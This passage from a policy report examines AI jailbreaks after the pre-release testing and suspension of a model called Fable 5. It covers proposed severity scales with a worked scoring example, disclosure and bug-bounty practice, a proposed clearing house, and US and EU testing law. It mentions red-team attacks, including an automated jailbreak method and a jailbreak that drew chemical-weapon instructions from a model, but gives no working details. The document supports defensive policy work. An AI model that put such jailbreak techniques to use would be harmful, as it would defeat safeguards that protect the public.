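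However, the pre-release finding of "no universal jailbreak" is less reassuring than it sounds. CNAS, citing Anthropic's documentation, reports that AISI developed a jailbreak within hours that worked on single exchanges with Fable 5, and within days extended it to long agentic tasks. If Anthropic's statement is correct, this jailbreak covered too few kinds of request to count as universal. A developer that reports finding no universal jailbreak should therefore say how broad a jailbreak must be to count, as FAR.AI does with its 75% threshold.

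Such results can also go out of date quickly. CNAS notes that in results published in January 2026, red-teamers found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's defences in 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts. None of those attempts could have used Boundary Point Jailbreaking, AISI's automated attack, which appeared a month later.

Outsiders also outnumber a developer's testers. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. If one in 100,000 of 200 million users spent an hour looking for jailbreaks, they would spend 2,000 hours in total, comparable to the whole pre-release effort. Few of them would have the skill of AISI's experts, but they would try things that a small team might not think of. A developer should therefore expect new jailbreaks soon after any popular release, and decide beforehand how it will judge them.

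### Grading a jailbreak

Software companies grade security flaws with a shared scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, but in June 2026 the AI industry had nothing similar. Anthropic published a draft with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners after Fable 5's return. It grades cyber jailbreaks from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The grade depends on four criteria:

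- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models. Output that speeds up experts scores highest. Output that an expert would have to sort through, because much of it is wrong, scores lower.
- **Breadth** is how many different targets or kinds of attack the method works on. A method that works on only one flaw scores zero.
- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little work and skill it takes to turn a known method into a working attack.
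- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could get the method. A public method gets full marks, and one that took months of specialist work or that a trusted person has kept secret gets none.

The points add up to a minimum grade. Reviewers can raise the grade but not lower it, for example if the developer has no quick repair or if one output is dangerous enough to matter by itself. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

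In an invented example, a jailbreak gets a model to find serious flaws in three kinds of business software that normally only a good specialist could find. The method needs a skilled user and about a day of retries, and the researcher who discovered it has told only the developer. For simplicity, the example scores each criterion from 0 to 4.

| Criterion | When the researcher reports it | If someone then posts the method online | Once free scanners find the same flaws |
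|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Breadth | 2 | 2 | Not scored |
| Ease of weaponisation | 1 | 1 | Not scored |
| Discoverability | 0 | 4 | Not scored |
| **Total** | **6** | **10** | **CJS-0** |

The model's output is the same in all three columns. Posting the method does not make it easier to weaponise, because ease of weaponisation is judged for an attacker who already knows the method.

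Adding the points can give odd results. A public, easy and very broad jailbreak that barely improves on existing tools would score 1 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 13, more than a secret one that gave expert-level help and scored 4 + 3 + 2 + 0 = 9. That order would be right if each point on any criterion multiplied the expected harm by the same amount. If that amount were three, for example, the first jailbreak would be 81 times as bad (3⁴). But it would be hard to establish that one more point of discoverability matters as much as one more point of capability gain. Reviewers can only raise a grade, so they could correct the secret jailbreak's grade if it was too low, but not the public one's if it was too high.

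The choice of baseline matters even more. By Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, the jailbreak of Fable 5 added no capability, so it would be rated CJS-0. SecurityBrief UK points out that under the draft a jailbreak can also be severe if it substantially reduces the expertise, time or resources an attacker needs, so showing that someone could have found the same flaws eventually does not rule out a severe rating. Another problem arises if four companies release models that will all do the same dangerous task. A jailbreak of any one of them adds little to what the other three already make possible, so it scores low, even though the four releases together made the task much easier.

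CNAS proposed four slightly different criteria a few days before Anthropic's draft. Three roughly match Anthropic's: how many subjects a jailbreak covers, how dangerous the unlocked content is, and how many people can obtain or reproduce the method. The fourth is depth, meaning whether the jailbreak works for a single answer, a conversation or a long task by an agent. Depth is worth scoring separately because, as OpenAI argues about GPT-5.6 Sol, serious cyberattacks need many exchanges with a model.

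The two proposals differ more over who would do the grading. Anthropic would use its scale to decide how quickly to respond. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to receive reports, reproduce each attack and try it on other companies' models. Based on the results, they would choose a government response, ranging from asking for a repair to cutting off public access. If CAISI had done this with the Amazon report before 12 June, officials could have checked before they acted whether GPT-5.5 found the same flaws, as had been claimed.

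Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* recommended that security practitioners follow Anthropic's proposal closely. In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, proposed its own rating system. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Forum's system also considers a jailbreak's scope and how easy it is to deploy. Agreement on criteria will help most if different people give the same jailbreak similar scores.

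### How outsiders report jailbreaks

Even a good grading system can't grade jailbreaks that nobody reports. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave argued in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* that most researchers have no safe way to report one. Rich Barton-Cooper finds jailbreaks himself and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, so both know the problem first-hand and stand to gain from better access.

They found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a specific route for reporting jailbreaks. Both companies run bug bounties that pay people for reporting jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A researcher has to apply, sign a secrecy agreement and submit the jailbreak for grading against criteria that the company does not share. The agreements still cover findings after the company has fixed the problem, and it is unclear whether they let a researcher warn a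 second company whose model has the same weakness.

After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic opened a more permissive channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of that model. It pays nothing, but anyone can use it without signing a secrecy agreement. Users can tell other affected companies about a jailbreak and publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to government pressure, since Anthropic kept its programme for weapons-related jailbreaks closed even though the danger there is at least as great.

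Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google says that fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines, so it prefers users to give feedback inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these feedback tools and found that they could report individual answers but not describe a method. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with partly redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply.

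Companies may stay silent partly because they fear lawsuits. If a company acknowledges a report and does nothing, a victim's lawyers could later use the record as evidence of negligence. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave have no direct evidence that this explains any particular case, and a company could also stay silent because its safety team is small or disorganised.

### The case for secrecy

Companies have good reasons to keep some details secret. Publishing a jailbreak before the developer has repaired it gives the method to everyone who wants to misuse the model. Even after a repair, the details could help someone find a close variant, because the repair may cover only the reported version. The same jailbreak may still work on other companies' models, including downloaded open-weight models that nobody can repair. The model's answers can themselves be dangerous, particularly if they contain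 correct instructions for a weapon.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept much of this. They would keep full prompts and harmful answers secret, but let researchers describe their work in general terms once the developer has fixed the problem or a reasonable time has passed. They would also let researchers inform governments and other affected developers. They think the present agreements protect companies' reputations more than the public. Secrecy without a time limit removes one source of pressure to fix a problem, because the company can leave it open without anyone outside finding out.

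Secrecy can also drive researchers away from bounties. Some will publish a jailbreak on social media rather than sign a confidentiality agreement, and Anthropic has warned that others may sell theirs on the black market if there are no legitimate, well-paid channels. A bounty is therefore less effective when skilled people refuse to sign its agreement.

### A shared clearing house

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish their grading criteria, keep bounties open all year and share jailbreak data with each other. As a later step, they propose an independent clearing house that would accept reports from researchers whose identity it had checked, grade them by one standard, and tell every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time. The companies would have a limited time to fix the jailbreak before the researcher could publish a description of it. The clearing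 house would pay rewards from a fund supplied by the developers and publish how many jailbreaks it received and how long each company took to fix them.

Their model is the CERT Coordination Center, which has passed reports of software flaws to the affected companies since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton and three other universities took a first step by releasing FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports about AI systems to the same centre. The tool is at an early stage, and developers can ignore the reports it sends them.

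The proposal would help most with jailbreaks that work on several closed models. If a method works on four companies' models and a researcher can tell only one company, the other three stay exposed. But a clearing house for jailbreaks would be harder to run than one for software flaws, which Anthropic notes are generally easier to find and repair. A repair to a model may miss close variants of a jailbreak, so it would be hard to decide when the period of secrecy should end. The clearing house would also need very good security, because thieves would want its collection of working jailbreaks.

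### Duties to publish and duties to test

The law could require a developer to publish its safety rules, test its models, let outsiders check its work, or get approval before a release. These duties are easy to confuse because a company's published framework usually describes tests. As of early December 2026, most American law on the subject concerns publication.

| Measure | Status | Main duties for developers | Must the government approve a release? |
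|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar to California's, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 | No |
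| EU AI Act and its code of practice | In force | Evaluate the most capable models, including by attacking them | No |
| US executive order of 2 June 2026 | In force | None, as testing by the government is voluntary | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress | Take part in government evaluations | No, but the government could block a dangerous model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Accept government evaluators inside the company | No, but the government could block a dangerous model |
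| MONITOR Act | Bill in Congress | Take part in government evaluations | Yes |

According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and California's law also protects employees who report dangers. The New York penalty for a first violation is up to $1 million. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes SB 315 as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers. An auditor can check whether a company did the testing it promised, but this does not involve trying to jailbreak the model.

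None of these state laws would necessarily have required a report about Fable 5. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the California and New York definitions of a critical safety incident generally require actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property, though they also cover some cases where a model deceives its developer. A jailbreak that researchers report before anyone misuses it probably falls outside both definitions. Regulators may therefore learn about dangerous jailbreaks only after someone has used them.

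Publishing a framework has some value because outsiders can compare what a company promised with what it did. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a consensus on this approach is emerging among American states and other governments. But a company can meet the duty to publish with a vague document. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the frameworks of five leading developers sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear rules about who makes decisions.

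EU law imposes the clearest duty to test. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing (red-teaming). Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. A template framework by METR (2025) gives an idea of what this involves: independent outside assessments, deadlines for reporting serious incidents, and a review of the framework at least once a year. In a later version, based mainly on the code, METR warned that it did not believe the template would reduce risks to an acceptable level. A company could therefore follow such a framework fully and still release a model that is too easy to jailbreak.

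### Voluntary testing in the United States and the bills in Congress

The executive order of 2 June encouraged developers and the government to cooperate on security, and it set up a clearing house for software flaws but not for jailbreaks. After the suspension, Anthropic promised to give officials early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials could attack both before release. It also promised to report significant jailbreaks quickly and to supply staff and computing power for tests. No law stops the company from changing these commitments.

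The US government has more influence than the word "voluntary" suggests, because it has shown it can use export controls to force a model off the market. Hashim, Irwin and Ford write in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that a licensing law would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. They also report that a White House body called the SI Force has given leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

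Congress has mainly debated how strict federal rules should be and whether they should replace state laws. A June draft would have given CAISI a basis in statute but could have overridden all three state laws on frontier developers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it would override so much state law.

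The FRONTIER Act grew out of that draft. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it in July, according to the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* reports that the July version would have let the government suspend a model's development or deployment, and would have taken precedence over new state laws on audits and incident reports. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that by mid-September, committees had approved 11 AI bills but none had reached the House floor.

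Pressure for compulsory testing grew in the autumn. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined FAR.AI, Consumer Reports and others in a letter asking Senate leaders for mandatory independent audits. Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which leaked in October. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. That would be hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement in June that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair process set out in law.

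The three main proposals in early December would all create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues describe the revised FRONTIER Act as the least prescriptive, because it sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm other people, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

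A licence would not by itself have prevented the dispute over Fable 5. The government had already helped to test the model before release, and the jailbreak would still have become known afterwards if officials had approved the launch. A licensing law would therefore also need rules for withdrawing approval that specify how severe a jailbreak must be, who confirms its severity, and how long the developer has to fix it before the model goes offline.
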